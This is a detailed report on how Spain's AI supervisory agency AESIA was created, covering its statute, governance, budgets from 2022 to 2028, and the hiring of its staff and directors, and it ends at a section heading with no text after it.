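# How Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA, was built: money, staff and offices from 2023

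## What is AESIA, and what had to happen before it could start work?

The Spanish Agency for the Supervision of Artificial Intelligence (Agencia Española de Supervisión de Inteligencia Artificial, AESIA) is the public body that oversees the use of AI in Spain. It is based in A Coruña, in the north-western region of Galicia. AESIA's *Información Institucional*, a self-description, describes its purpose as ensuring that people in Spain use AI safely and ethically. Much of its work comes from EU law. The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, requires each member state to enforce it through national authorities, and Spain created a new agency to do this while the regulation was still a draft.

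*Real Decreto 729/2023*, a royal decree of August 2023, is AESIA's founding text and contains the agency's statute. The full text is in the official state gazette (BOE). The statute gives AESIA its own legal personality and assets, and autonomy in running itself. It also attaches the agency to the ministry responsible for digital policy, through that ministry's State Secretariat for Digitalisation and Artificial Intelligence (SEDIA). The responsible ministry was the Ministry of Economic Affairs and Digital Transformation in August 2023, and has been the Ministry for Digital Transformation and the Civil Service since late that year.

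### A state agency, and why

A "state agency" (agencia estatal) is a legal form in Spain. Law 40/2015, which governs the country's public bodies, defines it as an entity the government creates to carry out programmes under government policy. A state agency can hold property, sign contracts and make binding administrative decisions. AESIA has the administrative powers its tasks require, except compulsory purchase. It is meant to work under a four-year management contract with the government, which sets its objectives, maximum staff and resources.

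The August 2024 revision of AESIA's initial action plan, *Memoria y Plan Inicial de Actuación* (2024), gives the reasons for choosing this form. An annex compares the state agency with three alternatives. A public business entity is normally funded by market income. A state-owned company operates mostly under private law and can exercise public powers only where a law grants them. The third alternative was to keep the work inside the ministry, under the looser rules that Spain adopted in 2020 for spending EU recovery money. A ministry department would lose any money it had not committed by the end of the year, whereas an agency can carry a surplus forward. An agency also approves its own list of posts, the official table of jobs, grades and pay, and is exempt from the check that state auditors make on a ministry's spending before payment.

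The first two alternatives were never very plausible for a body that fines companies and has nothing to sell. The case against staying inside the ministry is weaker than it looks. The annex relies heavily on the need to manage large recovery funds to tight EU deadlines, and the benefits it lists include the reuse of assets and a common technological model. None of this has much to do with inspecting AI systems. According to one cell of the table, a certain rule does not apply to "the SGAD", the ministry's secretariat for digital administration, so the drafters had probably adapted an analysis written for another body. The table also has no column for an independent administrative authority, the form that Spain's data protection agency has.

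That gap matters because of who controls AESIA. The head of SEDIA is automatically its president. Its board, the Governing Council (Consejo Rector), has nine members: the president, the director, four representatives of the ministry, one each from the finance and industry ministries, and one outside expert. The president and the ministry's four representatives hold five of the nine votes, and the president also breaks ties. The director runs the agency day to day, but reports to the president and works within guidelines set by the ministry. The president also proposes candidates for director. The statute provides for "technical independence", based on the staff's competence and professionalism, but its rules on appointments leave the ministry in charge.

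AESIA also has limited autonomy over its money. On 25 August 2026, the cabinet changed the legal ceilings on the agency's spending commitments for future years so that it could sign the agreements and service contracts it needed, according to the finance ministry (Ministerio de Hacienda, 2026).

The statute places a General Secretariat and two subdirectorates below the director. One subdirectorate handles reports and testing infrastructure; the other handles certification, trends, coordination and training. The action plan describes a larger future body, with three subdirectorates, a national certification centre and a council of 14 that adds five more ministries. AESIA's planned posts therefore do not match its legal structure, which is set by royal decree and cannot be amended by a plan of this kind.

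### What AESIA is for

AESIA inspects AI systems, checks whether they comply with Spanish and EU rules, and can impose fines where those rules provide for them. Under its statute, one department investigates and proposes corrective measures, the legal division reviews the file, and the director decides. AESIA can issue binding reports on whether a public body may start or continue using a system, but for private firms the statute allowed only non-binding reports until the European rules arrived. The statute leaves existing powers over medicines and medical devices with the health authorities, and those over employment relations with the labour ministry and its inspectorate.

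AESIA also promotes regulatory sandboxes, supervised schemes in which firms test AI systems against the legal requirements. It writes the technical and legal documents for these schemes and is supposed to make it easier for small firms and start-ups to take part. The statute adds a voluntary certification scheme with a quality seal, and annual prizes for organisations that earn the seal. Under the action plan, the certification centre would act as a notified body, an organisation that checks high-risk systems before they may carry the EU's CE mark.

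Much of the remaining work is advice and training. AESIA writes practical guides, runs courses and public campaigns, and gives technical help to judges who ask for it in disputes about AI. The statute also requires it to stimulate the market and encourage innovative uses. The agency therefore both promotes and inspects AI, as the government intended. La Moncloa's *AESIA* (2024), a presentation from the prime minister's office, describes the agency as central to gaining the benefits of AI while limiting its risks.

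Finally, AESIA is meant to represent Spain in the EU's system of AI supervision. The statute is out of date on this point, because its preamble relies on the Commission's proposal, under which each country would pick one "national supervisory authority" to oversee the law, deal with the Commission and sit on the European AI board. Spain later drew up a scheme that divides supervision among more authorities. In a note of 26 May 2026 on a Spanish AI bill, Ministerio para la Transformación Digital (2026) explained that products with their own safety rules, such as toys, vehicles and machinery, would stay with their existing authorities. AESIA would supervise most of the rest, including AI in employment, education and biometrics, but would share that work with the data protection agency and the General Council of the Judiciary. Under the action plan, AESIA remains the single point of contact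 and coordinates the sectoral authorities.

### From authorisation to a first director

The legal process began with the budget law for 2022, Law 22/2021 of 28 December 2021. One of its additional provisions authorised the government to promote a law creating the agency, and the same budget set aside five million euros for the launch, as the trade news site ESMARTCITY (2022) reported. Law 40/2015 requires a law to create a body of this kind, so the government could not create AESIA by decree. Parliament met this requirement a year later with the start-ups law, Law 28/2022 of 21 December 2022. By then the cabinet had chosen A Coruña as the agency's seat.

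On 13 June 2023 the cabinet put the decree containing the agency's statute on an urgent track, citing the obligations that the coming EU regulation would impose. It approved the text on 22 August. According to the finance ministry's record, *Real Decreto 729/2023* (Ministerio de Hacienda, 2023), the decree was published on 2 September and took effect the next day. ESMARTCITY (2023) reported the approval and noted that Spain was acting ahead of the European regulation.

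AESIA now existed in law, but the decree made a separate event of its start. The agency would begin to operate when its Governing Council was constituted, within three months at most, which meant by 3 December 2023. At that same first session the council was to appoint the director. (The action plan gives 15 days for the session instead of three months. The figure has no basis in the decree, yet it survived the revision of August 2024.)

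The ministry had announced the council's members by 13 December, when ESMARTCITY (2023) published the list. Carme Artigas, then head of SEDIA, presided. Nuria Oliver, who directs the ELLIS Alicante research foundation, was the expert member. The officials included Carlos Ruiz de Toledo Rodríguez. *Agencia Española de Supervisión de la Inteligencia Artificial*, by Artero Muñoz, Ruiz de Toledo Rodríguez and Mairal Medina, identifies him as the person in charge of the AESIA project. The agency had no director yet, and the council still had to meet "in the coming weeks" to settle the requirements for the post and the selection procedure.

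The announcement does not date the council's constitutive session, so it is unclear whether the council itself met the three-month deadline. The director was appointed six months after that deadline and nine months after the decree came into force. Applications opened on 8 April 2024, and the council appointed Ignasi Belda on 12 June, according to BOE's *Resolución de 12 de junio de 2024* (2024), which uses his Spanish name, Ignacio Belda Reig. The ministry's press release of the same day, Ministerio para la Transformación Digital's *El Consejo Rector de la AESIA nombra a Ignasi Belda como director* (2024), listed recruiting staff and starting activities as tasks for the coming weeks. Belda left at his own request on 6 January 2026, according to a notice in the BOE (2026), and Alberto Gago Fernández took over the next day, according to another (BOE, 2026).

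### What AESIA could not do in the meantime

The six months without a director mattered because, under the statute, the director awards contracts, carries out the budget, fills posts and decides on fines. The president could represent the agency and sign agreements for it, but could not easily stand in for an absent director. The statute names the heads of the General Secretariat and the two subdirectorates as substitutes, but the council appoints them on the director's proposal, so a new agency with no director had no regular way to appoint them.

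The director also drafts the management contract, on which a second set of restrictions depended. The statute gave the council three months from its formation to approve a proposal. The digital and finance ministries then had another three months to approve the contract by joint order. If a later contract is late, the previous one stays in force. AESIA had no previous contract, so it had to follow the initial action plan until the first one was approved.

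AESIA therefore could not set its own list of posts, because the council may approve one only within the staffing framework that the contract lays down. The AESIA plan says that, in the meantime, the government would have to change the ministry's list of posts to make room for the agency's staff. The ministry's undersecretary, a senior official, would decide which staff transferred, and they would keep their grade, seniority and pay. Performance pay for civil servants followed the ministry's rules, and the finance ministry had to authorise it in advance.

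The ministry's budget covered AESIA's expenses until the agency had its own budget approved by law. AESIA was to take over existing contracts and agreements within its field, and its director had a year from the start of operations to inventory its property.

Under the plan, the ministry would also continue to provide most of what an office needs to function, including staff selection, premises and security, training, IT, payroll and legal advice. The target was for AESIA to become fully self-sufficient within six months of starting operations. Oddly, the plan still included this target when it was revised in August 2024, although the six months, counted from December 2023, had run out in June, the month the council appointed a director.

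These rules let AESIA begin with borrowed staff and the ministry's money. They also required a decision from someone outside the agency for almost every step towards independence, from creating a post to paying a bonus.

### The AI Act timetable

AESIA had little European law to enforce in 2024. The statute ties the agency's power to impose fines to the EU rules, which apply in stages. The European Commission's *AI Act* page gives the official timetable, which the EU changed in the summer of 2026.

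| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Bans on prohibited AI practices |
| 2 August 2025 | Rules on governance and penalties |
| 2 December 2026 | New bans on AI systems that generate intimate images of people without their consent or child sexual abuse material |
| 2 December 2027 | Rules for stand-alone high-risk systems, for example in employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement |
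| 2028 | Rules for high-risk AI inside products that EU safety law already covers, such as medical devices and machinery |

The Act's bans began to apply in February 2025, less than eight months after Belda's appointment. August 2025 matters more for a supervisor, because the Act's rules on national authorities and on fines applied only from then.

Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the rules for stand-alone high-risk systems, listed in Annex III of the Act, by 16 months, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The law firm Cuatrecasas, in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), dates the regulation's publication to 24 July 2026. The National Law Review reports that it entered into force on 27 July, six days before the old deadline. The Slovenian regulator AKOS reports the same new date for Annex III systems, along with the two added bans. The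 Act will take full effect only in 2028, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing that its research service updated in October 2026.

The delay affects the largest part of AESIA's future work, because the Spanish bill assigns it mainly employment, education and biometrics. But the delay became law only in the last week of July 2026. Until then, the rules for those systems were due to apply on 2 August.

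## How much money did AESIA have, and where did it come from?

Parliament set aside €5 million for AESIA in each of the state budgets for 2022 and 2023. Neither sum belonged to the agency, which depended on the ministry's money until it got a budget in its own name for 2026. That budget was also €5 million.

### Five million euros in the ministry's budget

AESIA did not yet exist in 2022, so it could not spend any of the launch money that ESMARTCITY had reported. For 2023, AESIA's initial action plan lists budget line 27.08 467G.22611 for AI supervision. The number 27 stands for the Ministry of Economic Affairs and Digital Transformation, and 467G for the spending programme Research and Development of the Information Society. The code 22611 classifies the money as spending on goods and services. The ministry would have had to reclassify some of it to pay salaries, and the plan refers to future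 "budget modifications".

The two sums did not give AESIA €10 million to spend. Under the plan, the agency would need only about €1.45 million of the 2023 budget line. The rest would normally have lapsed at the end of the year, because the line belonged to the ministry, not the agency.

Officials were arguing over the amount before the agency had a statute. The budget was the main point of dispute between SEDIA, then under Carme Artigas, and other ministries, according to *What to expect from Europe's first AI oversight agency* (2023), an article by AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit that investigates automated decision-making. Carlos Ruiz de Toledo, a legal adviser in Artigas's office, said SEDIA wanted more than €5 million before the launch but needed the finance ministry's approval. One option he mentioned was to put the fines the agency would impose into its own budget.

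That would have let AESIA's income grow with its enforcement work. It would also have given the agency a financial interest in finding companies guilty, and no income until it could fine anyone. The statute of August 2023 does not mention fines among the agency's resources. The BOE text lists transfers from the state budget, payment for services, returns on assets, donations and sponsorship. It also allows any other resource that AESIA might receive, so a later law could still assign fines to the agency. Sponsorship is an odder inclusion, since the companies most likely to sponsor an AI event are ones that AESIA may have to inspect.

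Meanwhile, the government was paying outside organizations to design parts of the agency. According to AlgorithmWatch, the consultancy Deloitte and the association OdiseIA drafted guides on how companies could comply with the future EU rules. In December 2022, the government invited bids for a contract to define AESIA's internal processes and the professional profiles it would need. David Cabo, co-director of the transparency foundation Civio, objected that the agency would not retain knowledge acquired through tenders, whereas it would if the state hired civil servants. His objection also applies to AESIA's later budgets, which devote a large share to outside work.

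### What the plan expected AESIA to spend

The action plan contains estimates for 2023 and 2024. Its August 2024 revision still describes 2023 spending in the future tense, so even the 2023 figures are forecasts.

The plan projected spending of €1,447,640 for 2023, with €597,974 for staff and €849,666 for everything else. Several running costs, including electricity, taxes and conferences, were half their 2024 amounts, as if AESIA would operate for six months of 2023. It legally existed for only four months of that year.

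For 2024 the plan budgeted €2,508,181 for 41 posts and €2,491,819 for non-staff costs. These add up to exactly €5 million, so the drafters probably worked backwards from the money they expected to have. According to a footnote, they based the non-staff costs partly on other agencies' forecasts, adjusted to AESIA's staff numbers. This method produced some odd figures, such as €123 for a year of telecommunications services.

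The largest non-staff item in the 2024 plan was €1,173,100 for studies and technical work. Spanish budgets class this as work by other companies and professionals, so almost a quarter of the planned total would have gone outside the agency. The next largest item was €280,772 for relocating staff. The plan also included €206,218 for intangible investment (which covers software), €200,000 for meetings, conferences and courses, and €147,815 for travel.

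The planned staff costs of €2,508,181 for 41 posts work out to an average of about €61,000 each, though the plan does not give this figure. At that rate, the 80 employees the government later said it wanted would cost about €4.9 million a year, nearly all of the €5 million.

This is probably somewhat too high. The 41 posts include the director and eight officials at level 30, the top civil-service grade, and an agency that doubles its staff does not need twice as many managers. The other 32 posts cost about €50,000 each on average. If the 39 extra employees cost the same, all 80 would cost about €4.5 million. That still leaves only half a million euros for everything else, less than half of what the plan set aside for studies.

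### Why the ministry went on paying

Under article 134 of the Spanish constitution, the previous year's budget continues automatically if parliament has not passed a new one by 1 January. The 2023 budget, from December 2022, was the last that parliament passed before AESIA was created, and it was still the basis of state spending in 2026. On 23 December 2025 the cabinet set the rules for another extension, as Ministerio de Hacienda's *Acuerdo por el que se establecen los criterios de aplicación* (2025) records.

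AESIA came into being eight months after parliament passed the 2023 budget, so that budget had no separate entry for it. Extending a budget repeats its old entries, so AESIA had to rely on the ministry's own budget, the stopgap provided for in its statute. The action plan projected that this arrangement would last for the first year of operations.

Gobierno de España's *Respuesta del Gobierno*, a written answer to opposition members of parliament dated 11 December 2024, confirmed that the ministry's budget had covered all of AESIA's staff costs until then, but gave no amount. The next extended budget, for 2025, did not change this. Ministerio de Hacienda's *Gastos. Anexos de desarrollo orgánico y económico. Tomo III*, the volume that covers state agencies and similar bodies, lists only the transparency council under the digital ministry, not AESIA.

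Ignasi Belda, the director since June 2024, therefore had no budget to spend. BOE's *Orden TDF/774/2025* (2025), a ministerial order of 11 July 2025, partly remedied this by giving AESIA's director delegated power to spend the ministry's money on the agency's behalf. He could now approve expenses and propose payments from two sets of ministry funds, each up to a limit of €4 million. The limit was €500,000 for purchases through the state's central purchasing office.

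The order also covered salaries and performance pay, but that part had to wait for an agreement with another agency on using the state's payroll software. Legally, every decision under the order still counted as the ministry's. The €4 million limits applied to what the director could approve and do not show how much AESIA spent.

AESIA awarded a €41,710.48 contract to Integración Social de Minusválidos, a company in Barcelona. Belda signed the award notice, published by BOE (2025), on 4 December 2025.

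The budget extension made a separate budget harder to get, but it does not fully explain AESIA's wait. The finance ministry can evidently add a new body to an extended budget, because the one for 2025 included the Spanish Space Agency for the first time. Ministerio de Hacienda's *Estadísticas 2017* (2026), a set of tables from January 2026, lists AESIA as a new entity a year later, together with an authority for the protection of whistleblowers and the State Agency for Digital Administration. Some other obstacle or choice must have delayed AESIA for the extra year.

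### The first budget in AESIA's own name

The finance ministry labels an extended budget by the year it extends, so "2025-P" means the 2025 budget as it continues in 2026. Ministerio de Hacienda's *Presupuesto por programas. Tomo XXIII (Sección 33)* gives AESIA €5 million under that label, in the same research and development programme that contained the ministry's line in 2023.

| | Plan for 2023 | Plan for 2024 | Budget for 2026 |
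|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Staff | €597,974 | €2,508,181 | €3,007,220 |
| Goods and services | €787,031 | €2,220,401 | €1,721,370 |
| Investment | €62,635 | €271,418 | €271,410 |
| Total | €1,447,640 | €5,000,000 | €5,000,000 |

The 2026 budget is almost certainly the 2024 plan with one change, which is that about €499,000 has moved from goods and services to staff. The total is the same, and investment matches to within ten euros. The money may be the ministry's old budget line transferred to AESIA, because SEDIA no longer has any goods-and-services spending in that programme.

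The larger sum that SEDIA had hoped for had therefore not come by the start of 2026. The figure was still the €5 million that parliament had set aside for 2022, with no increase for four years of inflation or for the AI Act, which had been adopted in the meantime. By comparison, the data protection agency had €18.75 million in the extended budget for 2025.

At the plan's average cost, the 2026 staff budget would pay for about 49 posts. It includes slightly more for employees on labour contracts (€1,167,880) than for civil servants (€1,061,000), before bonuses and social security. Rent is only €7,950 because the city of A Coruña provides the agency's building.

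Having its own budget gave AESIA some freedom in how it divided the total. Under the statute, the split between most types of spending is an estimate, so the agency can move money from travel to studies, for example, but it cannot exceed the total for staff. AESIA may borrow only to cover short-term cash shortages, up to 5% of its budget, or €250,000 in 2026.

These are amounts that AESIA may spend. Its actual spending in 2026 will appear in its annual accounts, which the director must draw up within three months of the end of the year. State auditors then check the accounts, and the Governing Council has until 30 June 2027 to approve them before they go to the Court of Auditors.

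### Commitments for 2027 and 2028

Law 40/2015 limits how much of its future budgets a state agency may commit to agreements and contracts that run into later years. Such commitments use up part of budgets that parliament has not yet passed. AESIA's plans exceeded the limits for 2027 and 2028, so it needed the cabinet's permission. The cabinet raised the limits on 25 August 2026.

According to the Ministerio de Hacienda's *Autorizada la modificación de los límites de gasto* (2026), AESIA had existing commitments of €168,837 for 2027 and €87,636 for 2028. The new commitments were €2,982,180 for 2027 and €2,655,000 for 2028. The plans also included €1,095,000 for 2026.

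| Purpose | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Management support | €500,000 | €1,000,000 | €750,000 |
| University chairs in AI | €425,000 | €900,000 | €675,000 |
| Setting up and running a regulatory sandbox | – | €567,180 | €960,000 |
| Agreement with CiTIUS, a research centre at the University of Santiago de Compostela | €63,750 | €135,000 | €101,250 |
| Agreement on tests in real-world conditions | €63,750 | €135,000 | €101,250 |
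| Agreement on AI safety | €42,500 | €90,000 | €67,500 |
| Case-management system | – | €100,000 | – |
| Auxiliary services | – | €55,000 | – |
| Total | €1,095,000 | €2,982,180 | €2,655,000 |

Management support is the largest item, at €2.25 million over the three years, a third of the total. AESIA would obtain it through an *encargo*, an order that a public body places directly with a publicly owned provider instead of holding a tender. The €1 million for 2027 would be enough to fund about 16 posts at the plan's average cost. One likely reason to buy this help as a service is that the cost then falls outside the ceiling on staff spending. Cabo's worry of 2023 applies here too, because the people who learn how the agency works would be employed elsewhere.

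Another €2 million goes to the university chairs. They are an indirect way to strengthen supervision, though they may well produce useful research and train future inspectors. The sandbox is closer to AESIA's core duties, but its costs don't start until 2027. Nothing on the list is explicitly for inspections, although the case-management system and the support staff could be used for them.

Permission to commit money for future years does not provide the money itself. Including earlier commitments, AESIA has promised or plans to promise €3.15 million for 2027, more than 50% above its entire non-staff budget for 2026. If staff spending stayed at the level budgeted for 2026, the agency would need about €6.2 million in 2027 and €5.7 million in 2028, before paying for travel, electricity or anything else not yet under contract. It would have to cover the difference with a larger budget, a surplus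 or some other income.

A larger budget for AESIA depends on parliament. The finance ministry and Sumar, the junior partner in the governing coalition, opened talks on a 2027 budget on 16 September 2026, with housing as the main aim (Europa Press, *Hacienda y Sumar inician la negociación de los Presupuestos de 2027*, 2026). If parliament passes no budget by 1 January, the current one is extended again and AESIA starts 2027 with the same €5 million.

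## Who was hired, how, and where did they work?

AESIA grew more slowly than planned. Under its action plan, it should have had 41 people from 2024, but in August 2025 it had about 30, working in a temporary office in A Coruña. Recruitment was slowest for permanent contract staff. One competition for 19 posts ran from April 2025 to July 2026, and four posts stayed empty.

### Planned and actual staff

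AESIA's action plan set the earliest staffing targets of 23 people in the agency's first year and 41 from 2024, unless its duties grew. (The plan's unit-by-unit figures for the first year add up to 22.) In a parliamentary answer of 11 December 2024, the Spanish government wrote that AESIA expected to have up to 80 employees in 2024 and 2025.

| Date | Planned or expected | In post |
|---|---|---|
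| First year | 23 | – |
| From 2024 | 41 | – |
| 11 December 2024 | Up to 80 in 2024 and 2025 | The director, the secretary general, two division heads, a sub-director and some administrative staff |
| 1 August 2025 | – | About 30 |
| 19 December 2025 | 55 in the first quarter of 2026 | – |
| 1 July 2026 | – | 15 more people selected, contracts still to be signed |

The December 2024 answer lists some managers as examples but gives no total. The first employees had joined that summer. A year later there were around 30, according to a press release of 1 August 2025 from AESIA (2025), about 11 fewer than the plan's figure for 2024. In a release on 19 December, AESIA (2025) forecast a workforce of 55 in the next quarter, so it finished 2025 more than 25 people short of the government's figure of 80.

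Even the forecast of 55 may have been too optimistic. The competition for 19 permanent posts was still under way, and AESIA did not name the successful candidates until July 2026. Unless the forecast excluded those posts, AESIA was counting on people who could not start in time.

### How AESIA could hire

AESIA could not set its own list of posts until it had a management contract. Under the plan, any change to the existing list had to go through the executive committee of the Interministerial Pay Commission (CECIR), using an urgent procedure.

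It is unclear when this stage ended, or whether it did. The plan's August 2024 revision still describes the contract as something AESIA had yet to draft. AESIA's *Resolución de 19 de mayo de 2025* (2025) advertised a job whose duties included helping to reach the objectives "in the management contract", but the agency could have written that duty before the ministries approved the contract.

The plan was to staff AESIA mainly through posts transferred from the ministry and contract staff from outside. AESIA could also advertise its posts to civil servants elsewhere in the state administration. It chose managers and the director's secretaries by free appointment (*libre designación*), which involves no exam. AESIA publishes the post in the BOE, and civil servants who meet the requirements usually have 15 working days to send a CV. The director then chooses someone or leaves the post empty.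 The Governing Council must also approve the choice of secretary general and sub-directors.

The procedure for senior managers could be more elaborate. When AESIA advertised for a sub-director in March 2025, candidates had ten calendar days to apply. They had to explain in writing why they were suitable and rate themselves from 1 to 5 on 23 competences, including emotional balance under pressure (AESIA, *Resolución de 12 de marzo de 2025*, 2025).

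Permanent contract staff take longer to hire. Each year AESIA's president must ask the finance ministry to include the agency's posts in the state's offer of public jobs. Once the government has approved the offer, AESIA can publish a call open to people outside the civil service, and a panel ranks the candidates. The government approved the 19 permanent posts on 2 July 2024. AESIA published the call nine months later and the results two years after the approval.

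### The managers

AESIA's first call for applicants appeared in the BOE on 10 July 2024, four weeks after the council appointed Ignasi Belda as director. The call, *Resolución de 2 de julio de 2024* (AESIA, 2024), advertised posts for a secretary and the heads of four divisions: general affairs, legal affairs, budget and human resources. The columns for duties and desired experience were blank, and applications still went to the ministry's undersecretary rather than to AESIA.

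The table below covers the main management posts and the director's secretaries. The supplement is the part of yearly pay attached to the job, and excludes base salary and payments for level, seniority and performance. The last column shows the time from publication in the BOE to the signed decision.

| Published | Post | Level | Supplement | Result | Weeks |
|---|---|---:|---:|---|---:|
| 10 July 2024 | Heads of general affairs, budget and human resources | 30 | €28,541 | One filled, two left empty | 9 |
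| 4 September 2024 | Secretary general | 30 | – | Filled | 2 |
| 4 September 2024 | Sub-director for certification and training | 30 | – | Filled | 5 |
| 4 September 2024 | Sub-director for reports and testing | 30 | – | Left empty | 5 |
| 17 March 2025 | Two secretaries to the director | 17 | €8,447 | Both filled | 8 |
| 20 March 2025 | Sub-director for reports and testing | 30 | €49,839 | Filled | 10 |
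| 26 May 2025 | Head of the director's support unit | 30 | €47,014 | Filled | 6 |

Under the plan, each division head would cost €93,420 a year in total, only about €5,300 less than a sub-director. But in the adverts, the job supplement alone was over €21,000 lower for division heads. Either the plan's estimate of their pay was too high, or it included enough performance pay to make up much of the difference.

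AESIA left two of these posts empty, as its *Resolución de 13 de septiembre de 2024* (2024) records. They were for general affairs and human resources. Low pay might explain the vacancies, but a change of plan is at least as likely. The text of the plan, as revised in August 2024, merges general affairs into the legal division and human resources into the budget division, although the table of 41 posts still lists all four. AESIA may have stopped wanting four division heads while the call was open.

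The budget post went to an official from the transport ministry in Madrid. The secretary general, Francisco Javier Torres Gella, was a state lawyer who already worked in the legal office at AESIA's own ministry (AESIA, *Resolución de 20 de septiembre de 2024*, 2024). That may be why his appointment took only 16 days. In October the council appointed Juan Francisco Puentes Calvo, a member of the senior corps of secondary-school teachers, to run certification and training, but left the testing post empty (AESIA, *Resolución de 10 de octubre de 2024*, 2024).

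That was a more serious gap, because the sub-director for reports and testing is responsible for sandboxes and for reports on AI systems in the public sector. The second advert asked for experience of leading AI work, preferably in the public sector or a technology organisation, and a degree in information technology or a related field. AESIA filled the post in May 2025, nearly nine months after first advertising it. It chose María Esteller Fernández, a member of the education inspectors' corps who already worked one level lower in AESIA's other sub-directorate, according to AESIA's *Resolución de 27 de mayo de 2025* (2025). Her corps reflects how she entered the civil service and doesn't rule out later work on AI. Her promotion left her previous post vacant.

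AESIA also accepted officials from regional and local government for the post of head of the support unit, who helps the director with management and communication. AESIA's *Resolución de 10 de julio de 2025* (2025) records that the agency hired Leticia Vilar Pumares, the head of communication and IT at the provincial council of Lugo, also in Galicia.

Some of the appointments did not last. AESIA filled both secretary posts in May 2025, one with a member of its own staff and the other with an official from the Segovia traffic office. It advertised one post again in May 2026 and the other that August.

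### Analysts, graduates and specialists

AESIA began recruiting below management level on a larger scale in early 2025. On 24 February it opened a competition for five career civil servants: four system analysts for the two sub-directorates and one official for the budget division. Candidates earned points first for general merits and then for job-specific merits, as AESIA (2025) explained in a notice of 11 March.

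The agency also sought ten graduates on temporary contracts tied to Spain's EU-funded recovery plan. Applicants needed at least 28 of 80 points for their qualifications and experience to reach the interview. AESIA's *Resolución del Director General de la Agencia Española de Supervisión de Inteligencia* (2025) set a limit of nine months to complete the selection, unless the agency had good reason to take longer.

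The largest call, AESIA's *Resolución de 25 de marzo de 2025* (2025), appeared in the BOE on 1 April and covered the 19 permanent contract posts. An exam counted for 60% of the result and merits for 40%. AESIA published the final merit scores and called candidates to interview on 29 May 2026, almost 14 months after the call. It published the names on 1 July in its *Resolución de la Dirección de la Agencia Española de Supervisión de Inteligencia* (2026).

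| Permanent contract posts | Advertised | Filled |
|---|---:|---:|
| General graduates | 9 | 8 |
| IT applied to AI | 3 | 3 |
| Mathematics applied to AI | 1 | 1 |
| AI innovation systems | 1 | 1 |
| Communication | 1 | 1 |
| Institutional relations | 1 | 1 |
| Regulated sectors | 1 | 0 |
| Industrial sectors | 1 | 0 |
| Energy and the environment | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 19 | 15 |

The empty graduate post was one of two reserved for people with disabilities, and the rules did not allow AESIA to give it to a general candidate. AESIA found all the computing and mathematics specialists it had asked for, but nobody for the other three empty posts, which required knowledge of particular industries. This shortage may matter less for industrial products, because the Spanish AI bill leaves the supervision of many of them to their existing authorities.

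Together, the three calls of early 2025 covered 34 posts. Judging by their titles, nine were clearly technical: the four system analysts, the three IT specialists, the mathematician and the adviser on AI innovation. Another 19 were for general graduates, whose work could be technical, legal or administrative. The remaining six covered budgets, communication, institutional relations and the three industry fields.

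The calls also shifted AESIA towards contract staff. Its plan for 41 people included only ten on labour contracts, with career civil servants in nearly all the other posts. In March 2025 alone, AESIA launched calls for 29 contract staff. This was probably sensible, because it let the agency recruit engineers and mathematicians who had never taken a civil-service exam. But the permanent posts took more than a year to fill, and AESIA had no assurance that temporary staff would stay after it had trained them.

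By August 2026 AESIA had, or expected to have, a team of AI inspectors. Its *Resolución de 10 de agosto de 2026* (2026) advertised for a deputy sub-director to coordinate them, at level 29 with a supplement of €41,536. AESIA asked for experience of inspection work in any field, but not for a background in AI.

### Two directors

The search for AESIA's first director attracted 106 applicants. A committee of experts assessed some of them for Mayte Ledo, then the agency's president, according to the Ministry for Digital Transformation and Public Function's *The Governing Council of AESIA appoints Ignasi Belda as Director-General* (2024). The criteria included technical experience in AI, management skills, legal knowledge and contacts in business, government and universities. Ledo then proposed Ignasi Belda to the Governing Council.

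Belda came from outside the ministry. He is a computer engineer with doctorates in AI and in technology law. He had been director general of the Barcelona Science Park, and in 2019 he founded MiWEndo Solutions, which develops a device for detecting malignant polyps in the colon.

Belda ran AESIA for just under 19 months. The Secretaría de Estado de Digitalización e Inteligencia Artificial's *Resolución de 24 de diciembre de 2025* (2026) records that the council members present voted unanimously on 18 December 2025 to accept his request to leave. At the same meeting they chose Alberto Gago Fernández to succeed him from 7 January 2026. Gago took over the competition for the 19 permanent posts, which Belda had opened and which ended six months after Belda left.

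Gago, a policy official from SEDIA, the secretariat that oversees AESIA, replaced an AI specialist from outside. He had advised the head of SEDIA for four years, working on the creation of AESIA, the Spanish sandbox and the negotiations on the AI Act, and then ran a SEDIA office for digital strategy and international relations. Before that, he spent eight years at the European Commission, working on health and data policy. AESIA lists his fields as translation, European law, data protection and international relations. His experience should help with AESIA's EU work, but his appointment also brings the agency closer to a ministry that already controls its board.

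### The move to A Coruña

The cabinet chose A Coruña as the agency's seat in December 2022 from 16 candidates, after an advisory commission unanimously recommended it. Esmartcity.es reported that the reasons included the international projects of Galicia's university research centres and the chance to work with northern Portugal. The government also wanted to move public bodies out of the capital and bring skilled jobs to a region that is losing population.

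The choice made recruitment harder for the agency. Its plan relied on transferring staff who mostly worked elsewhere, and a significant share of the first 23 people would have to move. The plan therefore called for relocation incentives as one of AESIA's first measures. Some people were expected to refuse to move, and AESIA was to replace them as quickly as possible.

AESIA budgeted €75,592 for staff moves in 2023 and €280,772 in 2024. The 2024 budget works out at about €6,850 for each of the 41 planned posts. If AESIA hired some staff locally, the amount would be higher for each person who moved. Some officials came to posts in A Coruña from elsewhere, including the secretary general and the head of the budget division, who had both worked in offices in Madrid.

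AESIA was still working from Madrid at first, and Belda signed its appointment notices there as late as October 2024. In December the government expected current staff and those joining in the following weeks to be in A Coruña by the end of the year. AESIA got its first office in the city in February 2025, when the city council lent it temporary space. The minister, Óscar López, attended the opening, which coincided with a meeting of the Governing Council. By March, Belda was signing the notices in A Coruña.

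AESIA's permanent home is supposed to be La Terraza, a building the city offered as part of its bid. In August 2024, design work had begun, but AESIA and the city still had to sign an agreement on what the city would provide, according to the plan. Four months later, the government still described the refurbishment as a future project and gave no completion date. In August 2025, the agency's 30 or so employees were still in space lent by the city.

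## Was AESIA late, and was it too small for its duties?

AESIA started later than its own plan called for, but not later than EU law required. The supervision team in that plan was far too small for its duties. The most serious obstacle, however, was that Spain had not passed the law AESIA needs to impose fines when the EU's rules on fines began to apply in August 2025. A year later, the bill was still in parliament.

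### Deadlines missed and met

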